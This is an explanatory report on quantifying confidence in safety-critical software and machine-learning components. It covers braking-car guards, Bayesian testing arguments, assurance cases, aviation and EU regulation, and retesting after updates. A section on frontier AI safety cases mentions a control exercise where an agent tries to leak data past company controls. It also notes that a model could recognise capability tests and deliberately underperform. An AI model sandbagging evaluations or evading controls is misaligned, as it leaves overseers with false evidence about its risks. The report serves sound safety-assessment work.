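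Suppose that the braking car has a guard with its own radar, and that the guard can brake without the network's agreement. The guard's code may be perfect, but its radar can't be, because it detects some pedestrians and misses others. Let the network miss 1% of emergencies, let the guard's code be imperfect with probability 1%, and let $r$ be the share of the network's missed pedestrians that the radar also misses. The car then misses at most

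$$0.01 \times (0.01 + r)$$

of emergencies. If $r$ is 3%, that is 0.04%. If $r$ is 50%, because both sensors struggle with people who step out from behind vans, it is 0.51%. No proof about the code reduces $r$. Engineers have to measure it on emergencies that the network missed, and they would need about 100 emergencies to collect each one.

### Needless activation

A guard that can act alone can also act when it shouldn't. Littlewood and Rushby add the expected harm from these needless actions to the expected harm from missed ones. When the guard is rarely needed, the expected harm from missed actions is lower, but the expected harm from needless actions is not.

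Littlewood and Rushby calculate the expected rate of needless actions by multiplying the probability that the guard has a fault of this kind by the rate at which such a fault would trigger it. Suppose the guard's code has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a fault that makes it brake falsely, and a faulty guard would do so once every 100 hours. The expected rate is then one false braking in 100,000 hours, which is a fifth of the car's allowance of one in 20,000. Tests can support the 100-hour assumption with only 300 hours free of false braking, by the zero-failure bound. Without such tests, Littlewood and Rushby think a guard whose false alarms have serious consequences might need a probability of imperfection as low as $10^{-6}$.

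The expected rate averages over what the assessor doesn't know, and a manufacturer may care about more than the average. Every car runs the same code, so either all the guards have the fault or none do. A fleet with a 1 in 1,000 chance that every car brakes falsely once in 100 hours has the same expected rate as a fleet in which each car brakes falsely once in 100,000 hours, but the risk is different.

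A guard can also do what its designers specified and still cause harm. In May 1997 the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft was actually rolling that fast, and the monitor triggered a reset that temporarily blanked the instrument displays.

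Suppressing alarms can be dangerous too. In February 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate computer checked for low fuel, but the warning system discarded its warnings unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby, who suspect that the designers did this to avoid false alarms, would have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which would have given a much earlier warning and probably few false ones.

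### How much a failure-free test reduces doubt

Tests of a proved program can also make an assessor more confident that it is perfect. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a program is perfect and fears that it otherwise fails once in 1,000 demands. The program then passes 3,000 independent tests. A perfect program was certain to pass them, and the feared one had a chance of $0.999^{3000}$, or about 5%. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the program is imperfect falls from 10% to

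$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.0497}{0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.0497} \approx 0.55\%$$

The result depends heavily on the failure rate that the assessor fears:

| Feared failure rate | Doubt after 3,000 passes | Chance that the next demand fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.55% | 5.5 in a million |
| 1 in 2,900 | 3.8% | 13 in a million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.7% | 1 in a million |

If the feared failure rate is one in 100,000, the 3,000 tests hardly reduce the doubt, because an imperfect program would probably have passed them all. The doubt also matters less, because such a program rarely fails. The worst case is in between, at about one in 2,900, where the program fails often enough to be dangerous but still has a good chance of passing every test.

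An assessor usually can't say which failure rate to worry about, and conservative Bayesian inference doesn't require them to. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds which of the prior distributions consistent with them gives the highest chance of failure. If the assessor is 90% confident that the program is perfect and states no other belief, the chance of failure on the next demand after the 3,000 passes is at most about one in 76,000. An assessor who knew only about the passes, and initially thought every failure rate equally likely, would put the chance at about one in 3,000.

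Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues developed the method in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* to examine an argument they had encountered in the assessment of Sizewell B. The original requirement was that the plant's protection software fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but the experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler backup without software could support a stronger reliability claim. Part of the reasoning seemed to be that people who were fairly confident of one in 10,000 could safely treat one in 1,000 as true.

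Bishop and colleagues show that, before any testing, this argument requires far more than fair confidence. If the assessor has doubt $x$ that the failure rate is below $y$, and no other belief, the worst case is that the doubtful programs always fail and the others fail at rate $y$. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

$$x + (1-x)\,y$$

To get this down to one in 1,000 when $y$ is one in 10,000, the assessor has to be 99.91% confident.

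A few tests help a lot, because a program that always fails can't pass any. If an assessor is 99% confident that a program's failure rate is below one in 2,000, the worst-case chance of failure falls from 1.05% to 0.057% after 50 passes. But more passes never bring it below one in 2,000 unless the assessor also gives some probability to the program being perfect, for which a proof is good evidence. Bishop and colleagues think experts would find it easier to argue that a simple program may be completely right than that a complex one has faults that almost never matter.

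The worst prior also depends on the question. In the table, a very low feared rate leaves the most doubt about perfection, but using that rate to predict the next demand would understate the worst-case chance of failure by a factor of about 13. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* warns that mistakes of this kind are always optimistic.

The same paper applies the method to driverless cars. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure, before any road testing, that a car meets a goal of causing 100 times fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. This belief might come from a simple, verified safety system that backs up the learned parts. The worst case puts the other 10% at a death rate just above the human one, where the car fails the claim but is hardest to catch. With $p$ for the human rate and $\epsilon$ for the goal, the doubt after $n$ miles without a death is

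$$\frac{0.1\,e^{-np}}{0.1\,e^{-np} + 0.9\,e^{-n\epsilon}}$$

It reaches 5% after 69 million miles, compared with the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation. If the assessor starts out only 10% sure that the car meets the goal, reaching 5% takes 476 million miles.

The paper suggests basing the 90% on how many similarly verified systems turned out to have no safety faults. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula for past successes, eight such systems out of eight would justify 90%, but a system with learned components has few close precedents.

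The advantage also disappears once deaths occur. With 43 deaths, showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers takes 79 billion miles by the conservative method and about 5 billion by the conventional one. Moving to a new city can also require many more miles. If the car has driven its 69 million miles in one city and the assessor is 99% sure that it is at least as safe in another, it needs 19 million more miles there. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs 170 million, more than in the first city, where the assessor had a direct 90% belief that the car met its goal.

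### Assurance cases

These calculations combine evidence about one or two parts of a system. An assurance case combines all the evidence in a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* argues that an independent assessor should be able to check the case with much less effort than it took to build. The developers should also list every assumption they haven't justified, so that the assessor knows who is responsible for it.

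Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out a stricter form in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). Developers start with a claim about the system, divide it into smaller claims, and support each with evidence such as a proof or a test result. Arguments connect the levels. A side claim states why a step is valid, for example why the smaller claims together establish the larger one. Developers must also search for defeaters, reasons why a claim, an argument or a piece of evidence may be wrong, and record how they answered each one. The aim is a case so thorough that nobody can think of new information that would change the conclusion.

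For the braking system, the top claim could be that it is safe enough for dry roads at up to 54 km/h. A much simplified case would look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The code orders full braking in time whenever the detector reports a pedestrian | Machine-checked proof that includes timing | A sensor fault produces a distance of NaN |
| The detector misses at most one emergency in 100 | 459 emergencies without a miss | Too few of the emergencies were at night |
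| The car brakes falsely at most once in 20,000 hours | 92,000 hours of driving without a false braking | The grader overlooks some false brakings |
| The brakes slow the car at 7.5 m/s² or more | Brake tests on dry roads | Worn tyres |
| Side claim: the four claims above are enough | Hazard analysis and checks of the specification | A pedestrian steps out 15 m ahead |

Including a guard would add claims about its code and sensors to the argument. Robustness proofs could also be used to answer the objection that camera noise might change what the detector reports, at least for the recorded images.

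If an engineer shows that the distance can be NaN, neither the claim about the code nor the top claim is supported until someone repairs the code or the argument. A defeater that nobody has confirmed or refuted has the same effect. Some engineers measure progress by counting resolved defeaters, but *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains that the method doesn't define how much confidence each one adds. Resolving nine out of ten doesn't mean 90% confidence, because the tenth might be the lack of tests at night.

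To put a number on the whole case, an assessor can add up the doubts. With 1% doubt about each of the five claims, the total is at most 5%, so the assessor can be at least 95% confident in the top claim. This holds even if the doubts are connected. The test figures in the table are the ones for 99% confidence. If the engineers had stopped at 299 emergencies and 60,000 hours, the doubts would be 5% for each of those two claims and 13% in total. (Treating a test's confidence level as a probability in this way requires a prior belief, which the assessor can handle with conservative Bayesian inference.)

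### Safety cases for frontier AI models

Some AI developers and researchers want to use safety cases (assurance cases about safety) for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. A safety case can argue that a model cannot cause a certain harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the model can be trusted not to try to cause it.

Tomek Korbak, Joshua Clymer and colleagues sketched a case of the second kind, about safeguards, in January 2025. It concerns a hypothetical AI agent working inside an AI company, and its main evidence is an exercise in which testers make the agent try to leak data past the company's controls. Anthropic has written arguments about models already in use. In its 2025 sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4 and its 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, it judged the risk of harmful actions by the model itself to be very low but not negligible, without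 giving a probability.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate confidence for part of an existing template, which argues that a model couldn't significantly help cyber-attackers. They assessed the claim that the developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. This claim depends on three smaller claims and four side claims. For illustration, they assumed confidences of 60%, 90% and 80% in the three smaller claims. Multiplying the confidences for all seven gave 20%. Adding up the doubts instead gave a total above 100%, which left no confidence at all.

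To reach 95% for this fragment, every one of the seven figures would have to be about 99.3%:

$$0.993^7 \approx 0.95$$

Barrett and colleagues expect such high confidence to be extremely difficult to achieve, and the complete case has many more claims. Multiplying the confidence in each claim is valid only if the claims are independent. They also list independence as an assumption for adding the doubts, but the sum is an upper limit on the total doubt even if the claims are not independent.

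Developers cannot test a model for a kind of attack that nobody has imagined, so the template relies on monitoring after release. If monitoring may be too slow, Assurance 2.0 requires the developer to assess the remaining risk, which means estimating the harm from an attack that is still unknown. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more weight on making society resilient to such attacks.

They also had language models act as a panel of experts who estimate probabilities. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but a panel of similar models can make the same mistake every time.

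Doubts about quantified confidence predate frontier AI. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and C. Michael Holloway of NASA showed that proposed techniques for calculating confidence in assurance cases can give implausible results. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) responds with a simpler method that uses only elementary probability, and says that Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples don't affect this method. Bloomfield and Rushby still treat the number as an addition to the main tests of a case, which are whether its logic is sound and whether it has survived a determined search for defeaters. Their earlier paper, *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), also assesses the risks that remain after that search.

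This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't give frontier developers the figure they lack. Most of the numbers in the braking case come from counts of emergencies and hours, while those in the cyber-attack case come from judgement. Even if the arithmetic is correct, a number calculated from judgements can't be more reliable than the judgements themselves.

Barrett and colleagues see two possible improvements. A developer could put a probability into the claim itself, such as a limit on the chance of an attack that costs more than a stated amount, and argue for that figure directly. A developer could also make separate arguments for the same claim, since two independent arguments that each give 80% confidence would together give 96%. In practice, both may rely on the same tests of the model's abilities, and if the model recognised those tests and deliberately underperformed, both arguments would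 fail.

Developers can still use rough numbers to decide where to work next. Barrett and colleagues propose ranking defeaters by how much they could reduce confidence, how likely they are to be right and how much effort they would take to resolve. In their example, raising confidence in the weakest claim from 60% to 90% would raise overall confidence from 20% to 30%, while making the 90% claim certain would raise it only to 22%.

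## What regulators accept, and what happens after an update

A regulator has to accept the evidence about an airliner's software before the plane carries passengers. Developers usually present that evidence under DO-178C, an aviation standard that AdaCore's *What is DO-178C?* dates to December 2011. The standard came out with several companion documents, including DO-333 on formal methods.

### How aircraft software gets approved

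Engineers first work out how bad it would be if a function failed, then assign its software a level from A (a failure could destroy the aircraft) to E (no effect on safety). Level A has 71 objectives, level C has 62 and level D has 26. Most of them concern the development process, such as reviewing the requirements, linking the code to them, and deriving tests from them.

The higher levels also require more thorough coverage. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the code. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the car brakes when the detector reports a pedestrian and the distance is below 24.5 m, this takes three tests, one with both conditions true and two with only one of them true. Testers also use coverage to look for unintended function.

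DO-333 lets developers replace some reviews and tests with proofs. The method must be sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it may be false, and the developers must justify every assumption. If they prove a piece of code instead of testing it, they have no test coverage to measure, so they must show that the requirements are complete, that data doesn't flow where it shouldn't, and that there is no extra code. They must still run some tests on the real hardware. Airbus had used proofs in place of unit tests for some of the A380's software before DO-333 existed.

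### Approval without a measured failure rate

None of the 71 objectives sets a failure rate. Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C* explains that engineers can calculate how often a mechanical or electronic part will fail, but have no agreed way to do so for design errors. Aviation therefore relies on a process for finding and removing them. In the mailing-list message *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)*, Ellims (2015) recalls a conversation with certification officials at the US Federal Aviation Administration, who did not consider software failure rates because they did not believe anyone could calculate them reliably. The limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours applied only to hardware.

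The best argument for this policy is that tests can't confirm such a low rate, so any figure for software would be largely invented. Supporters also point out that, according to Daniels and Tudor, software failing to meet its requirements had not caused the loss of an airliner in nearly 30 years. If those airliners flew a billion hours, the zero-failure bound would support a rate of no more than about three losses per billion hours, which is close to the limit. But that rate would be an average over many programs and versions, and it would leave out accidents in which the requirements were wrong.

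The record also doesn't show why the process works. Rushby, in *Explaining Certification*, thinks this is worth knowing before anyone changes the process or extends it to cars. In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011), he reviews the evidence that it works and some possible explanations. One is that a careful process leaves many programs with no dangerous faults. If so, the record offers little reassurance about neural networks, because nobody expects a pedestrian detector to be perfect.

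The case for measuring the failure rate is therefore stronger for a learned component with a modest limit than for flight controls. Regulators haven't always required a measurement, even where one was possible. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a reactor protection system that was allowed one failure in 1,000 demands. The regulator based its licensing decision on qualitative arguments, and the utility volunteered the statistical tests separately.

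### New rules for learned components

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation. Their presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft that covers only networks trained on labelled examples before installation, and only up to level C. The presentation justifies this cap by the novelty of the technology, but the cap also limits learned components to levels where testing can feasibly confirm the failure rate. Aviation's usual limit for failures at level C is $10^{-5}$ per hour, which takes 300,000 failure-free hours to confirm at 95% confidence. Level B's limit of $10^{-7}$ takes 30 million hours. The first ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments. Publication was planned for June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists 31 December 2026.

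The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed its own general rules in November 2025, for AI that assists people or works with them. In *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, Ryan (2026) reported in September that EASA had not responded to comments on the proposal, and that a second proposal would apply the rules to particular areas of aviation. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggests that regulators ask applicants what the system should not be used for and how its developers verified that it works on new data. EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace also studied formal methods as a source of such evidence in a 2023 report.

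For road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers faults such as a broken sensor or a programming error. ISO 21448 (2022) covers harm that occurs without such a fault, for example when low sun hides a pedestrian from a working camera or a shadow makes the car brake. It classifies driving scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or harmless. Engineers have to make the known hazardous scenarios safer and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk meets a criterion they set in advance. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance for AI, including how to turn a requirement on the vehicle into requirements on the network and its training data, but the manufacturer still has to choose the numerical targets.

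The European Union's AI Act is the broadest of these rules. *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", and providers must declare the accuracy in the instructions for use. A single accuracy figure would be useless for the braking system because emergencies are so rare. *Article 9* is more helpful because it requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". Neither article sets these thresholds, but under Article 9 a provider could set separate ones for missed braking and false braking.

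Technical standards are supposed to supply that detail, and a system that conforms to them counts as complying with the law, but the standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard, on quality management. Partly for this reason, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. High-risk systems for public authorities can have until 2 August 2030, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

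Cars and aircraft are mostly outside these duties. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to their product group. The accuracy and robustness requirements apply to them only through each industry's own rules, such as those EASA is writing.

| Rules | Evidence on missed and wrong actions | Evidence on unintended function | Proof |
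|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C with DO-333 | Tests or proofs of each requirement | Tracing and coverage, or the substitutes in DO-333 | Allowed |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 (draft) | Performance against set thresholds | Limits on unintended behaviour at system level | Not required |
| EASA's proposed approach | Performance on new data, robustness, and tests of unusual cases | Monitoring for unexpected behaviour in use | Not required, but EASA has studied it |
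| ISO 21448 | Remaining risk below a criterion set in advance | Search for unknown hazardous scenarios | Not required |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Tests of requirements on the network and its data | Analysis of the network's errors and their causes | Not required |
| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Declared accuracy and tests against thresholds set in advance | Resilience to errors and faults, with no separate test | Not mentioned |

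### When an update needs a new approval

When developers change ordinary code, they can follow the links between code and requirements to find which tests to repeat. This doesn't work for a neural network, because retraining usually changes nearly all of its weights, and they all trace to the same requirement. A retrained detector may miss fewer pedestrians overall and still miss some that the old one found, so tests the old detector passed don't count as passes for the new one. Evidence about everything else is still valid, including the brake tests, the proofs about unchanged code, and the data on how often emergencies happen at night.

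The EU AI Act similarly requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification" (Article 43). Recital 128 applies this to any change that may affect compliance, such as a new operating system. Changes to a system that keeps learning in use are exempt if the provider specified them in advance and the first assessment covered them.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a more detailed scheme for planned changes. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan describes the changes, sets out a protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For a program that detects sepsis, the plan might allow retraining on data from new patients if the new version still finds at least 80% of cases and raises false alarms for at most 10% of patients without sepsis.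 If a version passes, the manufacturer can release it without a new application. The approval doesn't cover a version that fails or a change that the plan doesn't describe.

The FDA doesn't require a proof in such a plan. It approves a procedure instead of each model, so patient safety depends on whether the procedure's tests can catch a bad version.

### Testing again after a repair

One proposal for a system that fails during its final test was to repair the fault, treat the repaired system as new and repeat the same test. In the reactor case, that would mean another run of about 4,600 demands without a failure, which supports a limit of one failure in 1,000 demands with 99% confidence. This is less strict than it seems, because it ignores the failure as well as the earlier successes. A developer who can repeat the test indefinitely will eventually pass it with any system that sometimes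 works.

Littlewood and Wright propose a rule that counts both. The assessor starts with no reason to favour any failure rate and calculates how many demands the system must complete in total, given the number of failures so far. One version of the rule requires 99% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, and the other requires a 99% chance that the next 46 demands will all succeed.

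| Failures so far | Total demands, first version | Total demands, second version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 |

If the first failure comes on demand 1,000, the first version requires another 5,635 successes, more than the original test. If it comes on demand 4,602, only 2,033 more are necessary, so a system that has just failed gets an easier test. The second version always makes the next test harder than the last. After $j$ failures in $N$ demands, an assessor with these beliefs expects the next demand to fail with probability

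$$\frac{j+1}{N+2}$$

A first failure doubles the numerator, so the total must roughly double too. Littlewood and Wright prefer this version because it concerns how the system will perform. Being 99% sure that the rate is below one in 1,000 leaves a 1% chance that it is higher, possibly much higher.

Both versions assume that the repair leaves the failure rate unchanged. This is cautious if the repair works, because removing the fault lowers the rate. It is too optimistic if the repair introduces a worse fault, and Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that their model doesn't allow for this. The assumption may be reasonable for a one-line correction to ordinary code, but it isn't for a retrained network, which may have gained many new failures at once.

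### Comparing the new version with the old

A regression proof shows that a change had no effect beyond the intended one. The simplest form shows that two versions of a program give the same output for every input. Nobody has to write a specification, because the old version serves as one.

Suppose a programmer rewrites the code that finds the nearest pedestrian to read the list of distances from the end. If all the distances are real numbers, a verifier can prove that both versions return the same result. If the first distance can be NaN, the proof fails, because in that case the old version returns NaN and the new one returns the smallest of the remaining distances. Here the new version is better, but in general a failed proof shows only that the two versions differ. If the proof succeeds, any mistake in the old version is also in the new one.

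In 2020 Brandon Paulsen, Jingbo Wang and Chao Wang adapted the idea to neural networks with ReluDiff, which bounds how far the outputs of two closely related networks can differ over a region of inputs. Engineers can use it, for example, to check a network after compressing its numbers to fit a smaller chip. Retraining changes a network much more, and is meant to change some of its answers, so engineers usually can't prove that nothing changed.

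Statistics can help with the comparison. If the new network fails where the old one succeeded, the two must have given different answers. With $\delta$ for the share of situations in which they differ,

$$p_{\text{new}} \le p_{\text{old}} + \delta$$

A developer can run the old and new networks on unlabelled recordings from ordinary cars and have people review only the disagreements. Suppose the developer has 95% confidence that the old network misses at most one emergency in 10,000. If the two networks agree in 30,000 independent emergencies, the developer can also have 95% confidence that they disagree in at most one in 10,000. Together, these bounds give at least 90% confidence that the new network misses at most two in 10,000. This method reduces labelling but not the number of emergencies that must be recorded, and it helps most when the update is small.

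### A detector updated every month

Suppose that a regulator tightens the braking car's limit on misses from one in 100 to one in 10,000, and that the developer releases a new detector every month. Each release needs 30,000 emergencies without a miss for 95% confidence, or 360,000 a year. The cost depends on where the tests take place:

| Place | Effort for one release |
|---|---|
| Simulator, at five seconds per emergency | 42 hours on one computer |
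| Test tracks, at 20 emergencies a day | 50 tracks for 30 days |
| Public roads, at one emergency in 20,000 hours | 600 million hours of driving |

In practice the developer will use the simulator, so the main task is showing that its results apply to real streets. The developer must repeat some of that work every month, because a new network may respond to artificial images differently from the old one.

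A detector ten times better than required still has about a one-in-four chance of failing each month's test, so the chance that twelve monthly releases all pass is under 3%. For a 90% chance of passing all twelve tests without a miss, the detector has to be about 340 times better than required.

Testing many candidates also gives bad detectors more chances to pass. Suppose the developer trains 20 candidates a month, each of which misses one emergency in 10,000, and releases any that passes. Each has a 5% chance of passing, so at least one will pass in about 64% of months, even if every candidate gets fresh tests. To reduce that 64% to 5%, the developer has to test each candidate on about 60,000 emergencies or choose one candidate before the final test. Reusing the same emergencies every month causes a similar problem, because the developer gradually fits the detector to them.

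Each release also needs 60,000 hours of driving without false braking, which would keep 100 cars busy for most of every month.

Past releases can reduce these numbers only if the developer knows a great deal about them. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for past successes would justify 93% confidence in the next release if all twelve earlier ones were good. If "good" meant a miss rate of one in a million, about 3,800 tests would then be enough for 95% confidence, even if a bad release would miss only slightly more often than the limit allows. But showing that a single earlier release was that good would have taken three million tests.

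A fixed guard with its own radar and proved code can save much more testing, if it can brake without the network's agreement. Suppose the guard alone handles 30,000 emergencies without a miss. The car misses an emergency only if the guard does, so the limit holds for every future network. A second piece of proved code can cap the network's braking at 0.25 g. The network then can't violate the must-not-brake requirement, so 60,000 hours of tests on the guard cover every release. In the first year, the developer needs 30,000 emergencies and 60,000 hours instead of 360,000 and 720,000. These tests remain valid as long as the guard and the traffic stay the same and the network's gentle braking doesn't lead the guard into situations that the tests didn't cover.

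The saving mostly disappears if the guard can't meet the limit alone. Suppose that its code has a 1% chance of being imperfect and that its radar misses 3% of the pedestrians the network misses. The network then needs a miss rate of only one in 400, which takes 1,200 tests to show. But the 3% applies only to the radar paired with that particular network. Retraining might fix the misses that the radar would have caught, but not the misses of children behind parked vans, whom the radar can't detect either. To confirm the 3% again, the developer needs 100 cases in which the new network misses someone and the radar doesn't. At one miss in 400, that takes 40,000 emergencies, more than testing the whole car would take.

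Guards therefore save the most work where a simple sensor is good enough. In many factories, a robot stops when someone breaks a beam of light at the edge of its work area. If the stop works whatever the robot is doing, the owner can retrain the robot's control network daily without retesting the stop.
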